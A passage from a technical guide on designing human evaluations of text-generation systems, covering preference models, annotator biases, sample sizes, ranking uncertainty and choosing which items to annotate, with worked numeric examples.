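As a final check, the evaluator sets aside a fifth of each annotator's comparisons, keeping repeats of a pair together, and fits two models to the rest. One model uses the same facet weights for all annotators, and the other uses personal weights for each annotator. If personal weights don't predict the set-aside choices better than shared weights do, the evaluator has no good reason to use them.

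Personal estimates are usually more accurate if the model pulls them towards the group's average. Suppose true accuracy weights average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between people, and one annotator's estimate is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. The best compromise is

0.5 + 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.56

In the opening example, the raw estimate implies that this annotator prefers system A, but the adjusted estimate falls just below the 0.571 threshold and implies a slight preference for B.

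Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how hard personal weights are to estimate. They analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities were to them and then rated 29,347 chatbot answers. People differed in stable ways, most clearly in how much they rewarded length. The average effect of length was 0.23 on the study's standardized scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those effects follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, all else being equal.

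But most participants had only about six conversations. When the researchers estimated each person's weights from two random halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02. Simulations showed that we should expect a correlation this low with so little data, even when people do weigh qualities differently.

Personal information also did little to help predict which answers people would rate higher. A model with the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of unseen pairs correctly. Adding personal weights made no detectable difference. The most useful kinds of personal information improved accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model without personal information improved it by 1.11 points.

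An evaluator with only a few judgments per annotator should therefore estimate weights for groups rather than individuals. When systems are close, even a small difference in weights can change which one a group prefers. In the opening example, a group with an average accuracy weight of 0.60 would favour A, and one with 0.55 would favour B.

### Length, confidence and other cues

Hu, Song and colleagues (*DecipherPref*, 2023) studied what people reward in summaries. They took 5,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries on which OpenAI had collected preferences, and used GPT-4 to label most of the features of each summary, such as whether it was fluent or how many invented facts it contained. They counted every feature found only in the preferred summary as beating every feature found only in the other one, then used a Bradley-Terry model to estimate each feature's strength from these results.

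The strongest feature was serving the same purpose as the original post, such as asking for advice (0.074). Being unambiguous (0.059), matching the post's style (0.050) and being fluent (0.043) came next, ahead of containing no invented facts (0.038). Containing many invented facts was the weakest (0.007). Readers apparently penalized summaries with many invented facts but gave less credit for having none.

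These strengths don't measure how much weight readers gave each facet. If the preferred summary is fluent and faithful and the other is neither, the method credits both qualities, even if the reader cared about only one. Hu and colleagues found that good language and accurate content tended to occur together. A regression could separate their effects if the data contained enough trade-offs between them. GPT-4's labels also contained errors, with an accuracy of 89% for invented facts. Because the method pools all the annotators, it can't show whether they weighed qualities differently.

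Length had a clearer effect on preferences for news summaries than for Reddit summaries. Of the 12 text features that Chen and colleagues measured in the PRISM data, length had the strongest association with scores. Among answers to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length corresponded to 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt. The survey on priorities had not asked about length.

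Annotators who prefer longer outputs may be responding to quality rather than length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also the one designed to be better in 99.3% of comparisons. The researchers had 12 annotators judge pairs again after reversing the difference in length, but acknowledge that this didn't separate length bias from real quality. To test for length bias, an evaluator could pad a summary with repetition, keeping its facts the same, and see whether annotators prefer the padded version.

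Confident wording can hide errors from annotators, and some errors affect overall ratings more than others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers rate the overall quality of 900 outputs and another group mark ten types of error. When they regressed the ratings on the errors, they found that refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

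A second experiment suggests that annotators often missed factual errors, so the earlier result doesn't necessarily mean that they cared little about facts. The researchers secretly instructed chatbots to write in an assertive or a cautious way, and checked some of the answers themselves. Crowd workers found too few factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer.

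A low estimated weight for accuracy can mean that annotators don't mind errors or that they don't notice them. The evaluator can tell these apart by pointing out the errors to half the annotators before they choose. If those annotators choose the accurate output more often than the others do, the others probably missed the errors.

Other aspects of tone seem to matter less, at least on average across annotators. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports almost no correlation between whether people chose an answer and its sentiment (0.017) or politeness (−0.007). But the correlation with politeness would also be close to zero if half the annotators liked polite answers and half disliked them.

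### Fitting Bradley-Terry to mixed preferences

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system one strength, so it merges the preferences of annotators who want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that it does this in the same way as a Borda count if annotators compare all pairs equally often. The strengths then follow the systems' average win rates, whether or not the annotators share preferences.

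Suppose 60% of annotators give accuracy a weight of 0.8 and fluency 0.2, and the other 40% do the reverse. Four systems have these scores:

| System | Accuracy | Fluency | Total for accuracy-minded annotators | Total for style-minded annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

If the evaluator tests systems A, B and C, A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, so its average win rate is 70% and Bradley-Terry ranks it first. If the evaluator replaces C with D, A beats D every time and B beats D only 40% of the time. A's average win rate is then 80% and B's is 40%, so A ranks first. The order of A and B changes with the third system, even though annotators' preferences between A and B stay the same.

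Ranking by average satisfaction can also change the winner. Across all annotators, A's total averages 3.68 and B's averages 4.0, so B ranks higher. Bradley-Terry puts A and B in the same order when C is in the test, but not when D is.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more serious case. A chatbot that advises students on applying to college can mention Pell Grants, US government grants for students from low-income families. Most of its users are wealthier and would slightly prefer other information, while a minority would benefit greatly. If 80% of users lose one unit of value from hearing about the grants and 20% gain ten, the average gain is 1.2 units, yet 80% of users would vote against mentioning them.

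No method can always recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the result matters to the annotator. The Bradley-Terry ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction if the differences between annotators are independent and follow the same distribution for every system, and some mild conditions hold. These assumptions are unlikely to hold when one system appeals moderately to everyone and another divides opinion. Ratings can record strength of feeling, but only if annotators use the scale in comparable ways.

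A Borda count also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the test of A, B and C, if accuracy-minded annotators claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and their favourite, A, would win with 60%. Paid annotators have little reason to do this, but an organisation's own staff might if the result determines which system they have to use.

An evaluator who doesn't know which annotators used which criterion can change the model to look for signs that criteria differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a range of possible values to each chatbot answer instead of a single value, and calculated the share of the variation that came from differences between answers. With one version of the model, this share was 0.89 for comparisons on helpfulness and 0.77 for comparisons on harmlessness, but 0.53 when they mixed the two. Careless annotators could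 also lower the share, so a low value is a reason to examine the votes more closely but doesn't prove that priorities differ.

### Choosing whose priorities count

The simplest remedy is to fix the facet weights before seeing any results. This suits an organisation whose editor is responsible for the decision, and it prevents anyone from choosing weights that favour a particular system. But the weights need a justification. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation*, scored summaries of scientific papers on four facets, with weights of 0.1 for background and 0.3 each for method, result and conclusion. They derived the weights from one annotator's overall scores. The weights fitted those scores closely, but this doesn't show that other readers would agree with them.

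Evaluators can make fixed weights less arbitrary by reporting which weights would change the result. For example, reporting that "System A leads if accuracy has a weight above 0.571" is more useful than reporting a total based on a weight of 0.6. With more facets, the evaluator can recalculate the ranking for many plausible sets of weights and report how often each system comes first.

A weighted total also lets good style make up for an invented fact. To prevent this, Elhassan and colleagues reversed a clinician's vote whenever the clinician had rated the preferred answer lower on accuracy or harmlessness. This changed the ranking of the models. But letting the smallest difference in either rating decide the vote is itself a choice about weights. A minimum standard for accuracy is less extreme, because style can still decide between systems that meet it.

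Another remedy is to get the weights from the people who will use the system. Asking them to rate each quality's importance reveals little, because people tend to rate everything as important. In the PRISM survey, the average importance ratings out of 100 were 89.6 for helpfulness, 88.7 for factuality and 86.8 for fluency. Those ratings don't show how much fluency a reader would give up for a more accurate answer.

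Specific requests were more informative. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. The organisation could show readers pairs in which one summary is more accurate and the other more fluent, and find where their preference switches. Trained annotators can mark factual errors first, so that the readers' choices reflect what they care about rather than which errors they noticed.

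When groups of users want different things, the evaluator can report their results separately. Suppose 70% of editors and 40% of ordinary readers prefer system A's summaries to system B's. A panel with equal numbers of each group would favour A by 55% to 45%. But if editors are only 10% of the people who will use the summaries, weighting the groups by their real share gives A 43%, and B wins. The separate results also show that most editors prefer A, which is not clear from the 43% figure alone.

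The same problem arises when an evaluator uses human votes to check a model judge. *AltRA-Test* (2026) simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different views. A judge that followed the large group usually passed a test based on everyone's labels, but one that followed the small group rarely did. The researchers recommend separate tests when the judge has to represent each view.

The evaluator should choose the groups before collecting votes, since searching through many possible groups will turn up differences by chance. Groups based on how people will use the summaries may work better than demographic ones. In the PRISM data, adding demographics and chatbot experience made predictions of people's choices slightly worse.

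An evaluator can report facet scores without combining them into a total. If one system scores highest on every facet, it ranks first whatever the weights. Otherwise, readers can apply their own priorities, but an organisation that needs one summarizer still has to decide which facets matter more. It could drop the systems that fail its accuracy standard, publish the facet scores of the rest, and use its readers' weights to choose among them.

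## How many judgments are needed and how to spread them

Suppose annotators would prefer system A's summary to system B's for 60% of all articles. If the organisation compares the two on 50 articles and picks whichever wins more often, it will pick A about 92% of the time. That may be enough if it must choose one and a wrong choice would do little harm. To claim publicly that A is better, it needs a result that would rarely occur by chance, which takes about 194 comparisons. Estimating A's win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 385. Ranking all ten systems takes far more, because the evaluator has to distinguish even the systems that are closest in quality.

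### Sample size for two systems

A significance test starts by assuming that the systems are equally good, so the true win rate is 50%. With n independent comparisons, the observed win rate then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The difference between the systems is significant at the 5% level if the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%.

The *power* of the test is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the true win rate is p, the observed rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% power, p must lie 0.842 of these standard errors beyond the test's threshold:

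p − 0.5 = (1.96 × 0.5)/√n + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))/√n

Solving for n gives

n = [(0.98 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 62 |
| 65% | 85 | 113 |
| 60% | 194 | 259 |
| 55% | 783 | 1,047 |
| 52% | about 4,900 | about 6,600 |

Halving a system's lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

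The formula needs a value for p, which nobody knows in advance. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In its example, a system wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies that the study needs about 731 comparisons for 90% power. But that result is compatible with any true win rate from about 42% to 70%, so the study might need 62 comparisons or many thousands. It is safer to plan for the smallest lead that would change the decision. If the organisation wouldn't switch summarizers for a win rate below 60%, it should plan for 60%.

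Studies that are too small also exaggerate the differences they find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer system B. A study of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a study of 25 people does so only about 30% of the time. At least 18 of the 25 (72%) have to prefer B for the result to be significant, so any significant preference for B overstates the true 65%.

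For ratings, the sample size also depends on how much outputs and annotators vary, and simulation is the easiest way to find it. The evaluator assumes a difference between the systems, simulates thousands of studies with realistic variation, and runs the planned test on each. The power is the share of studies that find a significant difference in the right direction. Card and colleagues used variation typical of several large datasets and found that three annotators and 100 items are too few unless the systems differ by at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with unusually consistent data, detecting a 0.2-point difference on 100 items required ten or more ratings per item.

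### How close real systems are

In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft. Each system in a comparison had about 600 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. In nine of the ten translation directions with the most comparisons, the median gap between two systems was too small for these evaluations to detect reliably. For English to French, the smallest gap they could reliably detect was 3.8 points, but half the gaps were 1.2 points or less.

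Preferences between chatbots are often clearer. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, only 17.6% of Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had win rates between 40% and 60%. Pairs with a clear difference tend to get more votes, so this figure probably understates how common close pairs are. On a similar site for code, the share was 41%.

Evaluators can save judgments by stopping once the answer is clear, but they have to plan for it. Checking the results every day and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 produces far more than 5% false positives, because each check is another chance of getting one. Wei and colleagues plan three checks and require p to be below 0.0221 at each, which keeps the overall rate at 5%. They also abandon a comparison if p is above 0.5 at any check. In simulations, stopping early gave the same average power with 990 judgments as a fixed study with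 1,200, but it was less likely to detect very small gaps. Some newer tests stay valid even if the evaluator checks after every judgment, including the one used in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026).

### Ties and many pairs of systems

The sample sizes in the table count only comparisons with a winner. If 35% of comparisons end in a tie, an evaluator needs about 299 comparisons to get 194 with a winner. Counting each tie as half a win for both systems doesn't remove the need for these extra comparisons, because it reduces the noise but also moves the win rate closer to 50%.

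Ten systems form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.11% per pair. Detecting a 60% win rate then takes about 420 comparisons per pair, or 18,900 in total. The organisation's 3,000 judgments would provide only 67 per pair, enough to detect win rates of about 75%.

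Combining the pairs makes better use of the data. If the organisation spreads its 3,000 comparisons evenly, each system appears in 600. The difference between two systems' overall win rates then has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so gaps of 8 or 9 points are detectable before any correction for multiple tests.

Rating all ten summarizers first and then comparing only the best four also helps. With about 167 comparisons for each of the six remaining pairs, the organisation could detect a win rate of about 63% after correcting for six tests.

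### New items or repeated judgments

With a fixed budget, the evaluator can have annotators judge many items once or fewer items several times. The uncertainty in a system's average score is

variance of the average = item variance / N + judgment noise / M

where N is the number of items and M is the total number of judgments. Item variance measures how much the quality of the system's outputs varies from one item to another. Judgment noise measures how much judgments of the same output vary.

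Suppose the item variance is 1, the judgment noise variance is 2 and the organisation can pay for 300 judgments of a system. Judging 300 summaries once each gives a mean score with a variance of 1/300 + 2/300 = 0.010. Judging 100 summaries three times each gives 1/100 + 2/300 = 0.017. The second design would need 500 judgments to match the first.

The loss grows with the share of variance that comes from the items. In crowd workers' ratings from a 2021 translation competition, Wei and colleagues attribute 23% of the variance to items and the rest to annotators. Collecting three judgments per output instead of one would therefore increase the variance of the average by 46% for the same budget. In professional translators' ratings, the increase would be 20% for Chinese to English and 107% for English to German.

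When annotators judge both systems on the same items, the relevant item variance is how much the gap between the systems varies from item to item. Judging new items is still better than collecting more judgments per item, unless the gap is the same on every item, in which case the two designs are equally good.

Simulations based on real annotations also support judging more items once over judging fewer items repeatedly. Riley and colleagues found that rating each translation once gave more repeatable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Steen and Markert found that, at the same total cost, collecting one judgment per summary gave more statistical power and usually more reliable rankings than collecting several.

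*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves a similar result for comparing two classifiers using human labels that contain errors. With a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate classifier. For small budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception.

When comparing two classifiers with a fixed number of labels, it is usually better to label three times as many items once than to take the majority of three labels on each item. Taking the majority makes the better classifier's expected lead at most 1.5 times as large, while labelling three times as many items reduces the noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. This result can fail if the labelling errors favour the worse classifier or if new items are expensive. New items are rarely too expensive for news summaries,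 because generating another summary costs little and a second annotator labelling an existing summary would still have to read the article.

Repeated judgments are still needed to measure agreement and to check whether a model judge grades individual outputs correctly. The organisation could have a second annotator judge 30 of its 300 articles, which would cost 10% more.

Collecting several labels per item also helps when the evaluator wants to know how opinions vary. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) simulated comparisons between models that predict how people will label texts, for example as toxic or harmless. When the metric depended on the full distribution of answers, the most efficient designs usually had more than ten labels per item.

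### When one annotator gives many judgments

The sample sizes so far assume independent judgments, but 100 judgments from one person contain less information than one judgment from each of 100 people. An annotator may consistently prefer one system's style, and having them judge more articles won't remove that preference from the results.

For example, suppose annotators' personal tastes shift the gap between two systems' scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The average shift then has a standard deviation of 0.29 points with three annotators and 0.06 points with 60, however many articles they read.

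Steen and Markert used their crowd workers' ratings to estimate how much annotators and articles vary, then simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. Each study had 100 articles and three judgments per summary. A standard t-test at the 5% level should have found a difference in 5% of studies. When the same three annotators judged everything, it found one in about 40%. Even with 60 annotators, the rate was about 8%.

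One remedy is a *mixed-effects model*, which treats the annotators and articles as random samples from larger populations. Steen and Markert used one, an ordered logit model. Besides leniency and difficulty, it accounts for annotators who favour particular systems and articles that suit particular systems. A difference between systems then counts as significant only if it is large compared with all this variation.

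The other remedy is to design the study so that a simple test is valid. Each of Steen and Markert's annotators worked on only one of the 20 blocks of articles, so averaging each system's scores within a block gives 20 independent numbers per system, which can be compared with an ordinary paired test. For preferences, if the annotators all judge different articles, an evaluator can calculate system A's win rate for each annotator and test whether the average of those rates is above 50%.

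This approach needs a reasonable number of blocks. If three people judge every article, there is only one block and nothing to test. It also requires planning, because blocks will overlap if crowd workers can take as many tasks as they like. Readers often can't tell whether a study avoided these problems, because only 26 of the 95 studies in Steen and Markert's survey fully described which annotators judged what.

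A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how many extra judgments grouping requires. If each annotator makes m comparisons, and the results of any two of them have a correlation of r, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × r

With a correlation of only 0.05, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 3.45, from 194 to about 670, if each annotator makes 50, but only to about 280 if each makes ten. It is therefore worth hiring more annotators to do less work each until the cost of recruiting and training them exceeds the savings.

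*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in newer data. It uses a dataset in which 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. It simulates two models, one deliberately made worse, and tests whether 5,000 ratings are enough to detect the difference in accuracy. The p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for every conversation and 0.045 when it kept the same raters throughout. In another dataset, where people had rated online comments in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

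### Why 50 articles can seem like enough

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic, concluding in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?* that 50 articles are enough to identify the preferred model. They had people rank summaries by GPT-4 and two weaker models, FlanT5 and StableLM, for 100 articles from each of three news datasets. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 25 articles and 1,000 of 50 from each set of 100. None of the 50-article samples changed which model in a pair was ahead, but some of the 25-article samples reversed the order of FlanT5 and StableLM on the CNN/DailyMail articles.

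That is plausible when the gap is large. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, people preferred GPT-4 to StableLM 79% of the time, and a test needs only about 21 comparisons to detect a win rate that high. But StableLM beat FlanT5 by only 54% to 46%. If 54% is the true win rate, FlanT5 should win the majority of comparisons in about a quarter of samples of 50 articles with one judgment each. Averaging three annotators' judgments would make reversals less common but wouldn't eliminate them, so it is surprising that the study found none.

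Drawing samples from the same 100 articles also can't show whether the result from all 100 is correct. With one judgment per article, a win rate of 54% on 100 articles is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 64%. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that win rates varied considerably between samples and that they haven't established how many articles are needed to measure the strength of a preference.

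The question people were asked affected the results more than the sample did. StableLM won 21% of comparisons with GPT-4 when people judged the summaries overall, and 76% when they judged which one better captured the main details.

### Whether a repeat would give the same ranking

Riley and colleagues measure repeatability with *stable ranking probability*. They take two studies with the same design and list every pair of systems that differs significantly in the first. The second study matches the first only if it puts all of those pairs in the same order, even if its own differences aren't significant. The stable ranking probability is the share of matches over many pairs of studies.

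This measure is more sensitive than Kendall's tau to the difficult comparisons. Tau can stay high because most pairs of systems are easy to order, whereas a single reversal of a significant result makes the ranking unstable. However, a study that finds no significant differences always counts as stable, because it has no significant results to reverse. Evaluators should therefore also report how many pairs of systems differed significantly.

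Riley and colleagues recommend having the same person rate every system's translation of a given document. In simulations based on nearly 140,000 ratings, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability for English to German, compared with assigning translations without restriction. Standardizing each rater's scores helped most when translations were poorly assigned to raters. Dividing the work equally gave more stable rankings for English to German, but for English to Chinese, rankings were more stable when a few raters did most of the work. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, along with clear guidelines and training.

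Other researchers measure how much a ranking changes when they use only some of the annotators. *STABLEVAL* (2026) defines stability this way, using a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), an evaluation of speech systems for Indian languages, treats a ranking as reliable when its Spearman correlation with the full results reaches 0.95. Reaching 0.95 typically took 100 to 200 raters, which still left small differences in score uncertain.

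A ranking can pass a correlation threshold of 0.95 and still put the wrong system first. With seven systems, swapping the best two gives a correlation of 0.96. The full results also include the partial results, so the two would grow more alike as raters were added even if the full ranking were wrong.

### Bootstrapping a ranking

*Bootstrapping* estimates how much a ranking would vary by resampling the data that the evaluator already has. Suppose 20 annotators have each rated all ten systems' summaries of ten articles, with no article going to more than one annotator. The evaluator then takes these steps:

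1. Draw 20 annotators at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each annotator drawn, draw ten of that person's articles with replacement, keeping the scores of all ten systems together.
3. Calculate each system's average and rank the systems.
4. Repeat the process 10,000 times.

The resampling has to follow the study's design. Pandita and colleagues describe two other cases. If every annotator rated every article, the evaluator draws annotators and articles separately and uses the ratings that the drawn annotators gave the drawn articles. If groups of annotators shared batches of articles, the evaluator draws batches first, then articles and annotators within each batch. Drawing single ratings at random would break up these groups and make the ranking look too certain.

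Bootstrapping can't represent kinds of annotators who didn't take part. With only five annotators, it also understates the variance due to differences between annotators by about a fifth.

The 10,000 rankings show how often each system comes first, the range of ranks it usually occupies, and how often it finishes ahead of each of the others. If A finishes ahead of B in at least 97.5% of the rankings, the evaluator can treat the difference as significant at roughly the 5% level. When testing many pairs, the evaluator can use a stricter threshold.

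### Reporting systems that can't be separated

A hypothetical result for four of the systems might look like this:

| System | Average score | Range of ranks (95%) | Not separable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.31 | 1–2 | B |
| B | 4.22 | 1–3 | A and C |
| C | 4.08 | 2–3 | B |
| D | 3.70 | 4 | None |

The data can distinguish A from C but can't distinguish B from either. Dividing the systems into separate groups would be misleading, because putting B with A implies that B is better than C, and putting all three together hides the difference between A and C. Listing, for each system, the others that the data can't distinguish from it avoids both problems.

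Shared ranks are enough in simpler cases, such as Steen and Markert's coherence results, where the human-written references and one summarizer shared third and fourth place.

Clusters produced by ranking software also need checking. Earlier studies of whether machine translation had matched human translators treated clusters from TrueSkill, a method that rates competitors from their wins and losses, as evidence of statistical significance. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019) criticises this practice and recommends at least about 385 distinct translations for such studies, since a small sample can easily make a real difference look like a tie.

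An evaluation that finds no clear difference between two systems doesn't show that they are equally good. If A wins 26 of 50 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 38% to 66%, so either system could be preferred by a wide margin. If A wins 520 of 1,000, the interval runs from 49% to 55%. With that second result, an organisation that would pay more for A only at a win rate of 60% or higher can choose the cheaper system.

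## Choosing the items that best separate the systems

Some articles are more useful than others for telling systems apart. If ten summarizers write almost the same summary of a short weather report, rating those ten summaries will barely affect the ranking. An evaluator who could spot such articles in advance could spend the annotation budget on more informative ones. This is a form of *active sampling*, the use of automatic scores or earlier labels to choose what people judge, instead of drawing items uniformly at random.

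The chosen items should rank the systems as the full pool of items would, but that ranking isn't known in advance. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar and colleagues therefore estimated each item's usefulness from cheaper evidence and chose the items with the highest estimates until the budget ran out. They tested this on datasets where people had already judged every item, so they could compare each subset's ranking with the full-pool ranking.

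Their measure of closeness, soft pairwise accuracy, starts with a significance test on each pair of systems. The test gives a p-value for the claim that the first system is better, once on the full pool and once on the subset. The accuracy is the average, over all pairs, of

1 − |p on the full pool − p on the subset|

Suppose p is 0.02 on the full pool, which is strong evidence that A beats B. If p is 0.12 on the subset, the pair scores 0.90. If the subset reverses the order and p is 0.88, the pair scores only 0.14. But if A and B are nearly equal, with p-values of 0.45 on the full pool and 0.55 on the subset, the pair scores 0.90 even though the order has changed.

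### Five measures of usefulness

The first three measures use s, the automatic score of each system's output for the item, and M, the number of systems.

- *Low average score* is −(sum of s) / M. If most systems score badly on an item, it is probably hard.
- *Variance* is the sum of (s − average)² / M. It is high when the systems' scores are far apart.
- *Agreement* is Spearman's rho between the systems' scores on this item and their total scores on all items. (Zouhar and colleagues call it metric consistency.)
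- *Diversity* is minus the average similarity between the outputs of each pair of systems. It needs no quality score, only a way to compare texts.
- *Difficulty times discriminability* comes from item response theory, which the next part explains.

Here are the first three measures for three items and three systems:

| Item | System A | System B | System C | Average | Variance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
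| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | Undefined (all tied) |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.007 | −0.5 |

An evaluator looking for low averages would reject item 1 but couldn't choose between items 2 and 3. Item 2 is the better choice on both variance and agreement. Its scores are the most spread out, and they rank the systems in the same order as the systems' averages over all three items (0.73 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.57 for C).

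If every score on item 3 were slightly lower, the low-average rule would select it, although the systems hardly differ on it. Hard items are useful only if some systems do better on them than others.

The agreement result is partly circular, because item 2 helped set the overall order. Without item 2, the averages would be 0.65 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.70 for C, and item 3 would match the overall order perfectly. In a pool of hundreds of items, no single item has that much influence, but the rule still depends on the automatic score's overall ranking.

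Diversity has a different weakness, since two summaries can use different words and be equally good.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* comes from educational testing, where examiners want a short test that separates students well. It gives each student an ability and each question its own properties, and estimates both from the answers. Zouhar and colleagues treat systems as students and items as questions, and fit the model to automatic scores:

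predicted score = c / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The item's discriminability, a, controls how sharply the score rises as ability passes b. The highest score any system can reach on the item is c.

Take two systems with abilities of 0 and 0.5, and let c be 1. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, their predicted scores are 0.50 and 0.62. On an item with a = 4 and b = 0.25, their predicted scores are 0.27 and 0.73, so the second item separates the systems much better. An item with a = 4 and b = 3 is so hard that both systems score almost zero.

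The product a × b is 0, 1 and 12 for these items, so selecting by the product would pick the one that can't separate the systems at all. A more principled choice is *Fisher information*, which measures how much a score on the item is expected to reveal about a system's ability. It is highest when the item's difficulty is close to that ability. On translation data, the product (92.6% accuracy) and Fisher information (92.5%) did about equally well, probably because few items were far too hard for the systems. Difficulty alone (89.0%) and discriminability alone (88.7%) did worse than random selection (91.6%).

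### How much labelling the rules save

The main test used nine translation directions from the 2023 WMT competition (WMT23), with subsets of 5% to 50% of the items. MetricX-23, one of the best automatic measures of translation quality at the time, supplied the scores. The summarization test used the ratings that Fabbri and colleagues collected, with a language model as the automatic judge.

The budget columns show how much labelling each rule needed to match random selection. The last column averages the accuracies that Zouhar and colleagues list for ten translation directions from the following year, WMT24.

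| Rule | Accuracy, WMT23 | Share of random's budget, WMT23 | Share of random's budget, summaries | Accuracy, WMT24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.6% | 100% | 100% | 90.7% |
| Low average score | 92.6% | 85% | 74% | 90.3% |
| Variance | 93.0% | 81% | 83% | 90.4% |
| Agreement | 93.4% | 71% | 71% | 90.7% |
| Diversity | 93.0% | 77% | 89% | 91.2% |
| Difficulty × discriminability | 92.6% | 87% | 99.5% | 90.9% |

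If the agreement rule saved as much for the organisation choosing a summarizer, people could rate 213 articles instead of 300 and get an equally good ranking. With ten systems and one rating per summary, that would save 870 ratings.

The WMT24 results make such a saving much less certain. On average, the agreement rule did no better than random selection, and it did worse in six of the ten translation directions. Selecting for diversity still did slightly better than random. The main results depend on MetricX-23, so a different automatic score may explain part of the drop. Even so, an evaluator can't know beforehand whether a new set of systems will resemble those in WMT23 or WMT24.

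Choosing items with item response theory barely reduced the labeling needed for summaries. With 100 articles and about a dozen systems, the model has to estimate more than 300 parameters from fewer than 2,000 scores, which may be too little data.

The results depend heavily on the quality of the automatic score. Zouhar and colleagues repeated the translation test with 25 different metrics. BLEU and chrF, which count matching words or characters, gave subsets no better than random ones, or worse. BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model, was good enough to help. When no reliable score is available, they recommend choosing items for diversity.

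*Discourse Dependency* (2026), a study of English-to-Korean translation, used diversity to select documents. It ranked them by how much the compared translations differed and gave professional translators those with the most varied translations. It first left out passages whose translations differed so much that a system had probably malfunctioned. Without this filter, broken outputs would fill the sample. But if one system breaks down more often than the others, filtering hides a fault that users would notice.

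### Choosing items before the outputs exist

The organisers of a competition may have to choose the test items before they know which systems will enter. Zouhar and colleagues tried two ways to choose items without those systems' outputs. The first uses a model trained on earlier competitions to predict an item's usefulness from the source text alone. The second uses the outputs of a few available systems, called an *artificial crowd*, in place of the missing ones.

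Selecting items by predicted diversity worked best, using 79% of the budget that random selection needed on WMT23. Selecting by predicted agreement needed 90%, and selecting by predicted low average scores needed 107%. An artificial crowd of four systems gave about the same accuracy as the trained predictors.

A simpler method groups the source texts by topic and takes the most typical text from each group. It needs no earlier labels and reached an accuracy of 92.3%. It also avoids near-duplicates, which the other rules can select because they score each item separately.

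Source text only weakly predicts translation difficulty. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) compared predicted difficulty with people's scores for translations by the same system. The best predictor reached a correlation (tau) of 0.182. Text length reached 0.121, and difficulty ratings from two language models reached 0.072 to 0.104. Even an idealised predictor that gave each text one difficulty for all systems and languages would have reached only 0.224, because the texts that are hard to translate differ between systems.

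### Items that take longer to judge

Hard items also tend to take longer to annotate. In the translation data, lower automatic scores correlated with longer annotation times (0.33), and single items took from under 10 seconds to over three minutes. Fifty hard articles may therefore take as long to annotate as 80 ordinary ones.

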